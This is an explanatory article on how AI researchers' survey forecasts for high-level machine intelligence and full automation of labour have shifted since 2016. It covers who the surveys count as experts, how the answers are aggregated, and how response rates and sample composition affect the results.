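# How the views of AI experts, and the people counted as AI experts, have changed since 2016

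## What is AI expert opinion, and in what ways can it drift?

AI expert opinion usually means AI researchers' answers to surveys about the future of their field. Most of the attention has gone to when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do, and how likely the result is to be a catastrophe. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time among people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, then fell to 1,580 in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

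In 2016, the survey respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2023, fourteen months later, it was 2047. The date had moved by only one year in the six years before that, and then moved by thirteen. Perhaps many researchers changed their minds at once, perhaps different researchers were answering, or perhaps the figure is less stable than it looks.

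A little of the oddity comes from counting in calendar years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first write-up of the 2022 results, gave the date as 2059 instead of 2060 and described the change since 2016 as eight years, because the event had gone from 45 years away to 37. Both ways of counting are right. A forecaster who learns nothing new keeps the same date, and the distance to it shrinks by a year every year. The jump remains when the forecast is measured as distance, which fell by eight years between 2016 and 2022 and by another thirteen, to 24 years, by 2023.

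### How answers become a date

Forecasters call this kind of prediction a timeline. It is usually the year by which a person or group sees a 50% chance that AI will have reached a stated level. The dates above are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks that are meant to be done by a human, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

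A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI, even though it is hard to think of an occupation as anything other than a set of tasks.

To get the 2023 figure, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. Survey researchers call the list from which they draw the people they invite a sampling frame, and in practice it is their definition of an expert. As Grace and colleagues point out, the people on this list are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%, down from 17% the year before. The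 HLMI date is based on usable answers from 1,714 of those who replied.

About half of those 1,714 people saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in how many years it would take to reach each. The rest saw three spans of time (10, 20 and 40 years) and filled in the probabilities. Either way, each person supplied three points on a graph of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using a standard family of curves called the gamma distribution, and then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first respondent gives to HLMI by year t, F₂(t) the chance that the second gives, and so on up to n respondents, the group's chance is

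F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The name for this averaged curve is the aggregate forecast.

The method can produce "2047" even if no expert gave that answer. If one expert were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and another were certain that it would not arrive before 2100, their averaged curve would stay at exactly 50% for seventy years, and any date in that period would summarize their views equally well.

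The choice of average matters too. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 answers. Among people who answered in years, the median was 20 years to an even chance of HLMI, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few answers were enormous. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves (with very low confidence that this is an improvement) and to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers, which gives 2073 from the same questionnaires.

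None of this explains the jump, because AI Impacts calculated the 2022 and 2023 dates in the same way. Chance differences in who replied don't explain it either. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds among respondents who had filled in years, after trimming the most extreme answers, and found a difference of about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

That test cannot account for the people who never replied, about five in six of those invited. If their views differ from respondents' views, the result has non-response bias. Grace and colleagues looked up public details for samples of both groups and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, though most of the traits they checked had no significant link to answers about HLMI. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could not look up non-respondents'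 opinions. A steady bias distorts measured change less than it distorts any single figure, because if the same sort of person stays away every time, every forecast date is off by a similar amount.

### Three sources of drift

A real change in the average can have three causes.

A composition effect is the part of a change in the average forecast that comes from asking different people. For example, if a survey team invites only professors one year and adds company researchers the next, and the newcomers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, the average date moves earlier even though no professor has changed their forecast. Conversion is the part that comes from people changing their minds. A professor who said 2060 last year might try a new system and now say 2045. A wording effect is a difference that comes from how the question is worded. A team might replace "every task"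 with "most tasks" and get a date ten years earlier.

Some evidence supports the story about professors and companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Some worked at universities and others at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The academics were more sceptical that AI that automates AI research would set off explosive growth. The sample is small, and the interviews were about explosive growth, not the date of HLMI. But if the two groups also differ on dates, the proportion of each in a sample will affect its average forecast.

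Wording is the least likely explanation for the jump between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that it can compare rounds, as Grace explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Adamczewski notes a small exception, which is that "the next 20 years" refers to a different period in each round. Wording matters far more in comparisons between surveys, or between questions in the same survey. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, collected in the same month from people on the same list, are 69 years apart, a much larger difference than the surprising thirteen-year jump. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for that gap, but if the two questions describe the same event, it is a wording effect.

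Composition and conversion are much harder to separate, because ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that AI Impacts puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. Some people have taken part more than once, but the published results compare one sample with another. The invented figures below illustrate the problem with the average number of years until HLMI in two surveys of 100 people, under two different histories.

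| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changes | 75 academics say 40 years, 25 lab researchers say 20: average 35 | 25 academics say 40 years, 75 lab researchers say 20: average 25 |
| Only minds change | 75 academics say 40 years, 25 lab researchers say 20: average 35 | 75 academics say 30 years, 25 lab researchers say 10: average 25 |

The average falls from 35 to 25 in both histories, so it can't show whether nobody changed their estimate, as in the first, or everybody lowered theirs by ten years, as in the second.

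If the team records who belongs to which group, it can do better. Write w₁ and w₂ for a group's share of the sample in the first and second survey, and m₁ and m₂ for that group's average answer. The change in the overall average is then

Σ (w₂ − w₁) m₁ + Σ w₂ (m₂ − m₁)

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The first sum is what the changing mix contributes, and the second is what changes inside the groups contribute. In the first history the whole ten years fall into the first sum, and in the second history they fall into the second.

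Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, which could have produced a composition effect. To check, they compared 2023 respondents from the two original venues with those from the four new ones. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by about a quarter of a year, so the added venues explain almost none of the thirteen-year shift.

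But the check covers only the groups that somebody recorded. Not everyone who published at the two original venues in 2022 had published there in 2021, and when newcomers join a field, opinion within every recorded group can shift even if nobody changes their mind. The second sum in the formula counts that shift as people changing their minds. Recording more and narrower groups would reduce this error but never eliminate it.

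A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would settle it. A change in someone's answers then reflects conversion or careless answering. But members drop out, perhaps the busiest first, and a panel that began in 2016 would not include researchers who entered the field later, so it would miss the composition effect. Studying drift properly takes both panels and repeated cross-sections. For most of the period since 2016, there were only repeated cross-sections; the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025.

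### Consensus and central estimates

A date such as 2047 is a central estimate, the middle of a set of opinions. Consensus means that the opinions are close together. News reports tend to confuse the two ("experts now expect..."), which is a serious mistake in this field.

Among the 2023 respondents who gave years, Adamczewski found that the 15th percentile answer was 7 years until an even chance of HLMI and the 85th percentile answer was 50 years, so the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073. Those who gave probabilities were no closer to one another. For HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile answer was a 4% chance and the 85th was 75%. For FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty, and few were close to the average.

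The median forecast can move a long way without any change in how much experts disagree. Suppose five experts forecast 2040, 2050, 2060, 2080 and 2120, and a year later each moves their forecast ten years earlier. The median goes from 2060 to 2050, but they disagree exactly as much as before. Disagreement can also shrink while the median stays the same, if the earliest and latest forecasts move towards it.

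Readers of the ESPAI graphs can easily miss how much the respondents disagree, because the shaded band around the 2023 curve is narrow, and narrower than in 2022. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shrank because the sample grew, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that the respondents' predictions had not converged. Adamczewski estimates that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. The respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% chose "not much" and 10% chose "a lot".

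Some of the spread must come from people reading the question differently, but probably not all of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that substantial disagreement remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

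### What rests on the figures

That report also shows why drift matters outside survey research. Sarma and colleagues direct their first recommendations mainly at US government policymakers, and their summary opens with the shift of expert forecasts towards the near term, citing 2047 and the thirteen-year move as the survey evidence. They wrote in early 2026, when the answers behind that date were more than two years old. They argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved in the same direction, but warn that each method has serious limits. Their argument is reasonable if the survey forecast moved because researchers saw new evidence, but the more it moved because the sample changed, the less support the survey adds.

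Definitions also tend to get lost when people repeat a figure. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment on top of capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and disregard adoption. Most writers leave out FAOL, which has the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

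Drift also matters for some forecasting questions about the far future, where the answer will be whatever a later group of experts says. Anyone who forecasts on such a question is also forecasting who those experts will be.

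## Who has been counted as an AI expert since 2016?

In most large surveys since 2016, an AI expert is anyone whose name was on a paper at a leading conference a year or two earlier. This rule is easy to apply and leaves a survey team little room to favour people whose opinions it likes. Seniority doesn't matter, so a student who was the sixth author of one paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory.

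### The lists behind the surveys

For the first round of ESPAI, in 2016, AI Impacts wrote to authors from two machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. Grace and colleagues explain that the other half of the addresses went to a different survey. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from those two conferences, three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR).

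Other teams have drawn up their own lists. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) report on a late-2019 survey sent to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much broader group in the summer of 2024. They took papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Their list includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

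For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute picked about 340 experts from four professional groups instead of starting from a list of authors.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | under 2,350 | 352 | over 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
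| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | – | 1,580 | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Selected computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists | – | about 340 | – |

The invitation figures for 2016 and 2022 are estimates. The 2022 figure is the number of replies divided by the response rate. The 2016 figure is an upper limit, because AI Impacts describes that year's response rate as somewhat higher than the 15% of 2023, and 352 replies at 15% would mean about 2,350 invitations.

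The response rates also need care, because survey teams count replies differently. AI Impacts puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 4% counts the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, and the 7.6% matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. The 2023 ESPAI has a rate of 18% if everyone who opened it is counted. If only finished questionnaires count, the rates are 14% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey.

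ESPAI did better on either measure, and money is probably a large part of the reason. Grace and colleagues tested this in a pilot that offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everybody $50. They also sent at least four reminders, while O'Donovan and colleagues sent two and paid nothing.

The share of people invited to take ESPAI who finished it rose from about 12% in 2022 to about 14% in 2023, even though the headline response rate fell slightly. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents got to the end, compared with 95% in 2023, so the lower headline rate does not necessarily mean that interest fell.

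None of these response rates is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Surveys sent to more people had lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. In 2022, another team surveyed authors from computational linguistics conferences, and 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, or about 5%.

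### What growth does to the list

The table allows a rough estimate of how fast the pool of eligible people has grown. If half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML came to about 4,300 people, the two conferences had about 8,700 reachable authors. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at one or both conferences in 2022, and 58% of 18,459 is about 10,700. The equivalent 2016 figure was below 2,350, so the pool at these two conferences grew at least fourfold in seven years. Some of that growth could come from better searching, since AI Impacts has changed how it looks for email addresses from round to round.

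The number of experts also depends on the survey team's criteria. O'Donovan and colleagues found more than seven times as many names in four years of arXiv papers as the 2023 ESPAI team found in one year of publications.

Growth changes who is on a list of recent authors even when the rule for getting onto it stays the same. Suppose that 90% of the researchers who publish in one year go on publishing in the next, and that enough newcomers arrive for the total to grow by a fraction g each year. In the long run, the share of authors who are in their first k years of publishing is

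1 − [0.9 / (1 + g)]ᵏ

With no growth, 41% of authors would be in their first five years. With growth of 25% a year, close to the estimated rise from 8,700 to 10,700, the share would be 81%. The 90% retention rate is invented and real careers are less regular, but growth raises the share of newcomers at any constant rate of departure. If the field stopped growing, the same rule would gradually pick people with longer careers.

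The people who answer ESPAI are fairly new to their work. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how long, and the median was five years. At least half of them therefore probably started in their main area in about 2018 or later, after AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers they contacted for the first time in 2019 had expectations similar to those of the 2016 respondents, so newer respondents don't necessarily hold different opinions.

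The publication rule's second weakness is that it excludes people who don't publish. Some of the engineers and researchers who build the most capable models work on projects their employers keep secret. However much they know, they drop off the list after a year without a paper at a qualifying venue.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly for this reason, because researchers at companies and in the public sector use it. Even so, 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% covered both industry and government. This may be partly because people in companies are less willing to answer surveys. But posting a paper on arXiv is still publishing, so a list of arXiv authors also misses people who don't publish, though it misses fewer people than a list of conference authors does.

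ESPAI misses, or could miss, many people who work at frontier AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. That number is equal to 42% of the 2023 ESPAI sample. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Many of the signatories have surely published at one of the six venues at some point, but ESPAI surveys only people who did so in the previous year.

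The statement can't replace a survey of these people, because everyone who signed it agreed with it, and it is unknown how many employees read it and decided not to sign. But it does show that more than a thousand people at frontier companies were willing to publicly endorse an opinion about the future of AI, so it is a little odd that the best-known expert surveys still reach them mainly through their conference papers.

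### Where the respondents come from

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,609 people gave both a forecast for HLMI and the region of their undergraduate degree. Of these, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe, 26% in North America and 4% elsewhere. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked people where they work. Of those who answered, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China, and 29% of respondents lived in the European Union.

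These breakdowns don't contradict each other, because someone who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian in one and American in the other. But it is surprising that the UK's figure (11%) is higher than China's (8%), and this probably reflects how the survey worked more than the field itself. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work at University College London, point out that their questionnaire was only in English and that their list consisted of people who publish in English.

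Geography matters because researchers' forecasts differ by where they studied. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. That gap is nearly as large as the thirteen-year shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, and the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all found a gap in the same direction. A survey that reached fewer graduates of Asian universities would probably produce a later date, even if it asked the same questions.

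### Who replies

In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They recorded each person's gender, region, citation count, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia, guessing some of these from public information.

Respondents and non-respondents differed most in where they worked. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If they made up 30% of non-respondents, they would make up about 18% of respondents. Since the overall response rate was 15%, roughly 10% of industry researchers would then have replied.

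Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which implies that about 10% of women replied. They made up only around one in ten of either group, which limits how much their underrepresentation could shift an average. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as people on the list overall, which also implies a response rate of about 10%. People in Asia were 84% as likely, for a rate of about 13%.

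The differences in response rate by industry and by citations seem most important, because they add to the skew already in the sampling frame. A list of last year's authors in a growing field leans towards people early in their careers, and the well-cited minority on the list answers less often. Company researchers are left off the list if they don't publish, and those on it are also less likely to reply. Respondents to an "expert survey" are therefore less likely to be famous or to work at a frontier laboratory than most readers would guess.

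It is less clear that this distorts the forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in HLMI dates by number of citations, although they had citation counts for only 229 of the people who gave a date. But AI Impacts notes that the average date would have been earlier if people in Asia had replied as often as everyone else. By the same reasoning, the average estimate of extinction risk would have been higher, although people also dispute whether those who worry about extinction are more likely to take part.

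### Other definitions of an expert

Before ESPAI existed, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used four definitions of an expert. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. AGI is a loose term for AI with the breadth of human intelligence. The most-cited list covered all years, so they replaced authors who had died with living ones. Such a list has the opposite bias to a list of last year's authors, and they describe its members as senior and older than the average academic.

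Under their definition, HLMI only had to match a typical person's work in most professions, a much lower bar than ESPAI's. They also asked how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
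| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The groups' estimates of the date were within ten years of one another, but the AGI group's average for the risk of catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited authors and four times that of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom report 18% for all respondents, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the philosophy and AGI conferences, which they had organised or hosted. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the combined figure would be about 12%, because the groups with the highest response rates would count for less.

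Their survey also recorded one expert's reason for refusing to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, replied: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents to answer and got three replies. These didn't suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three replies are weak evidence.

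A different approach is to ask people who have studied when advanced AI might arrive, which most AI researchers have not done. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or something similar would arrive, only 7.6% answered "a great deal". A researcher who specializes in making image classifiers more efficient, for example, may never have tried to work out when machines will be able to do everything.

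Leaders in AI safety have thought about when AGI might arrive. In February 2026, organisers of a gathering on existential security surveyed leading figures in the field, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. About half of the 59 gave a date between 2032 and 2037 for a 50% chance of AGI. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle 70% of answers about HLMI spanned more than four decades.

Expertise alone does not explain the difference. The safety leaders answered 28 months later, after much progress, and their question set a lower bar than "every task". They had also chosen their careers partly because they believed powerful AI could arrive soon and go badly. People who looked into this and concluded there was nothing to worry about would have chosen other work and would not have been invited to take part.

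With LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid depending on any one community. When it published its first results, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The policy specialists made up 35% of the experts, and many of them came from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. The panel also had 60 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reports separately from the experts'.

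The panel's experts differ greatly from ESPAI's, since more than half are economists or policy specialists. This may not matter much. The institute compared the four groups on questions about the pace of progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is decent evidence against large differences between professions, but weaker evidence about smaller ones, because the groups are small. It also provides little evidence about the frontier companies, since only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

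The word "expert" is sometimes used even more broadly. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about the state of the world in 2035. All 350 are experts in foreign policy. More than 80% of them expect the governance of AI to be fragmented, and they are a sensible group to ask about that, probably more so than people who publish machine learning papers.

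The respondents are less familiar with questions that depend on how the technology develops. When asked who will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, 46% said a few actors and 54% said dozens of states and other organisations. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split reflects two views of how AI will develop. If ever-larger models keep getting better, frontier AI will stay too expensive for all but a few, but new algorithms or chips could make it cheap. Foreign policy experts have no special knowledge of which is more likely, and readers wouldn't know that from a headline about what 350 experts think of AI's future.

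## How have experts' timelines for human-level AI moved?

ESPAI is the best source on how experts' timelines have changed, because AI Impacts has asked similar researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. The table gives the aggregate forecasts from the first three rounds, as Grace and colleagues report them. The figures in brackets show the time from each survey to the forecast date.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
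|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) |
| 2022 | 2029 (7 years) | 2060 (37 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2027 (4 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the wait for human-level AI as 37 years, although 2060 is 38 years after 2022. The survey ran from June to August, so a wait of a little over 37 years ends in late 2059 or in 2060.

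The HLMI date barely changed over the first of the two periods that AI Impacts measured, then moved sharply earlier over the second. Between 2016 and 2023 it moved an average of two years earlier per year, but that rate is wrong for both periods.

The flat stretch rests on two surveys six years apart. AI Impacts ran no survey in between, so the average forecast could have changed and then returned to where it was. The steep stretch also rests on only two surveys, and projecting it forward gives a nonsensical result. If the expected wait had kept shrinking by thirteen years every fourteen months, it would have reached zero around the end of 2025.

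Still, even the more cautious half of the answers shows the drop. Respondents who fill in probabilities always give later dates, but in 2023 their estimate was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years that both groups combined had given in 2022. ChatGPT launched between the two rounds, but the timing alone can't show whether it caused the drop.

AI Impacts gave the results of the 2024 round a title ending in "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. The announcement doesn't give a year for "sooner".

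### Dates and distances

Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by one year while the wait shrank by eight. Strictly speaking, a forecaster who learns only that time has passed without HLMI should not quite keep the same date, but move it slightly later. Suppose that a forecaster in 2016 gave HLMI a 5% chance of arriving by 2022, and 2022 came without it. The forecaster can now rule out those six years, and the other 95% of the probability lies ahead. Half of 95% is 47.5%, so the new 50% date is the year in which the old curve stood at 5% + 47.5% = 52.5%. In general, if F is the old curve and s is the year that has now arrived, the new 50% date m satisfies

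F(m) = [1 + F(s)] / 2

On a curve that rises by about one percentage point a year near its middle, the passing of time alone would move the forecast date for human-level AI two or three years later. The 2022 respondents moved it one year earlier. They therefore expected slightly faster progress than that shift implies, though the difference is small enough that "flat" is a fair description.

In 2023, the lower half of the curve seems to have shrunk towards the present by roughly the same proportion throughout, something over a third. The 10% date moved only two years earlier, against thirteen for the 50% date, but it was only seven years away to begin with. The wait until the 10% date fell from seven years to four, a cut of 43%, and the wait until the 50% date fell from 37 years to 24, a cut of 35%. Rounding to whole years could account for the difference between those percentages.

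The 10% date is therefore a poor test of the experts' record. A well-calibrated forecaster should see nine out of ten such dates pass without the event, so if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would be very weak evidence against the 2023 respondents.

### Full automation of labour

The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, whereas the HLMI date stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then dropped sharply. The gap between the two dates grew from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, then shrank to 69 in 2023, presumably because respondents treat two very similar questions as different ones.

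I would not be justified in reading much into the rise.

Fewer people answer the FAOL question (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI), and their answers range from a few decades to many centuries. The later fall is better supported. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had answered by giving years, and found that chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 200 tries.

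The method of averaging can also create or hide a trend in these figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives the median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Counting from 2016, the 50% answer gives 2116, which is also the aggregate date from the 2023 survey. Someone who compared the 2016 median with the 2023 aggregate would conclude that opinion hadn't moved.

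### Forecasts for single tasks

AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners can't tell from a real one by a hit artist. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks and asked each respondent about four, so each task received around 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This is less demanding than HLMI's standard of "better and more cheaply than human workers", and Grace and colleagues warn that the difference in format may affect the answers.

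Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. AI Impacts had asked about 32 of the tasks in identical wording in 2022. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of these and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Among the nearer milestones, the forecast for writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list moved earlier by the most. Among the distant ones, full automation of labor (FAOL) moved earlier by the most, followed by automation of the occupation "AI researcher" and then high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

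By contrast, when Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the newer surveys, 15 had moved later and only three earlier. Yet over the same seven years, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results may come from measuring changes in dates rather than in waits. The expected wait for HLMI fell 47%, from 45 years to 24. The table shows how the other forecasts would have changed if every wait had shrunk by the same proportion.

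| Wait in 2016 | Date given in 2016 | Wait in 2023 | Date given in 2023 | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2021 | about 3 years | 2026 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 2026 | about 5 years | 2028 | 2 years later |
| 15 years | 2031 | 8 years | 2031 | none |
| 30 years | 2046 | 16 years | 2039 | 7 years earlier |
| 45 years | 2061 | 24 years | 2047 | 14 years earlier |

Every wait in the table gets shorter, but the predicted date moves later for anything that respondents in 2016 expected within 15 years. Most of the single tasks were expected fairly soon, so a general shift towards expecting faster progress could have made most of their dates move later.

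The first row is also easy to misread. AI Impacts kept the old tasks in the questionnaire even if a lab had arguably achieved them already, and the curves it fits to the answers start on the day of the survey. A task that the 2016 survey dated to 2021 could therefore only move later by 2023, even if the 2016 forecast had been exactly right.

Proportional shrinking can't explain every change, though. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to replace people in four occupations. By 2023, the predicted date for AI researchers was earlier than in 2016, but the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later. The later dates for truck drivers and salespeople could fit the upper rows of the table, but the later date for surgeons doesn't fit, because Grace and colleagues plot surgeons among the distant milestones, where the same shrinking would have moved the date earlier.

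The later date for surgeons is the most important part of this mixed pattern, because HLMI has to be able to operate on patients. If researchers estimated their HLMI date by asking when AI would master the last of the hardest tasks, a later date for surgeons should have kept the HLMI date from moving earlier, unless they had previously based it on an even harder task. More likely, many respondents answer the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast the field is moving. In that case, the thirteen-year drop reflects a change in that impression and is weaker evidence that researchers reconsidered the particular obstacles.

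The pattern also makes it easy to quote the survey selectively. Writers can accurately cite its HLMI forecasts as evidence that AI has outrun expectations, or its forecasts for the 15 tasks as evidence that AI has disappointed.

### Speed before and after HLMI

Another set of questions gives a third route to a date. AI Impacts asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the way to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered a fraction f of the way in T years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is

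T × (1 − f) / f

If a researcher has seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL. However, the projection covers only the respondent's own area, and the slowest area would determine when machines could do everything.

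In every round, most respondents also said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023). The share was no higher in 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI had moved earlier, than in 2016. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers changed their forecasts because their own specialties had sped up. They may have been impressed by progress elsewhere in AI.

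Researchers now expect HLMI sooner, but their views on how quickly things would move afterwards have barely changed. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically accelerate within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median chance of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%. Within thirty years of HLMI, it rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the later rounds.

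### Results from 2019 and 2026

Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys. The 296 researchers whose forecasts they report expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. But in ESPAI's own comparison, the forecasts for most tasks were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

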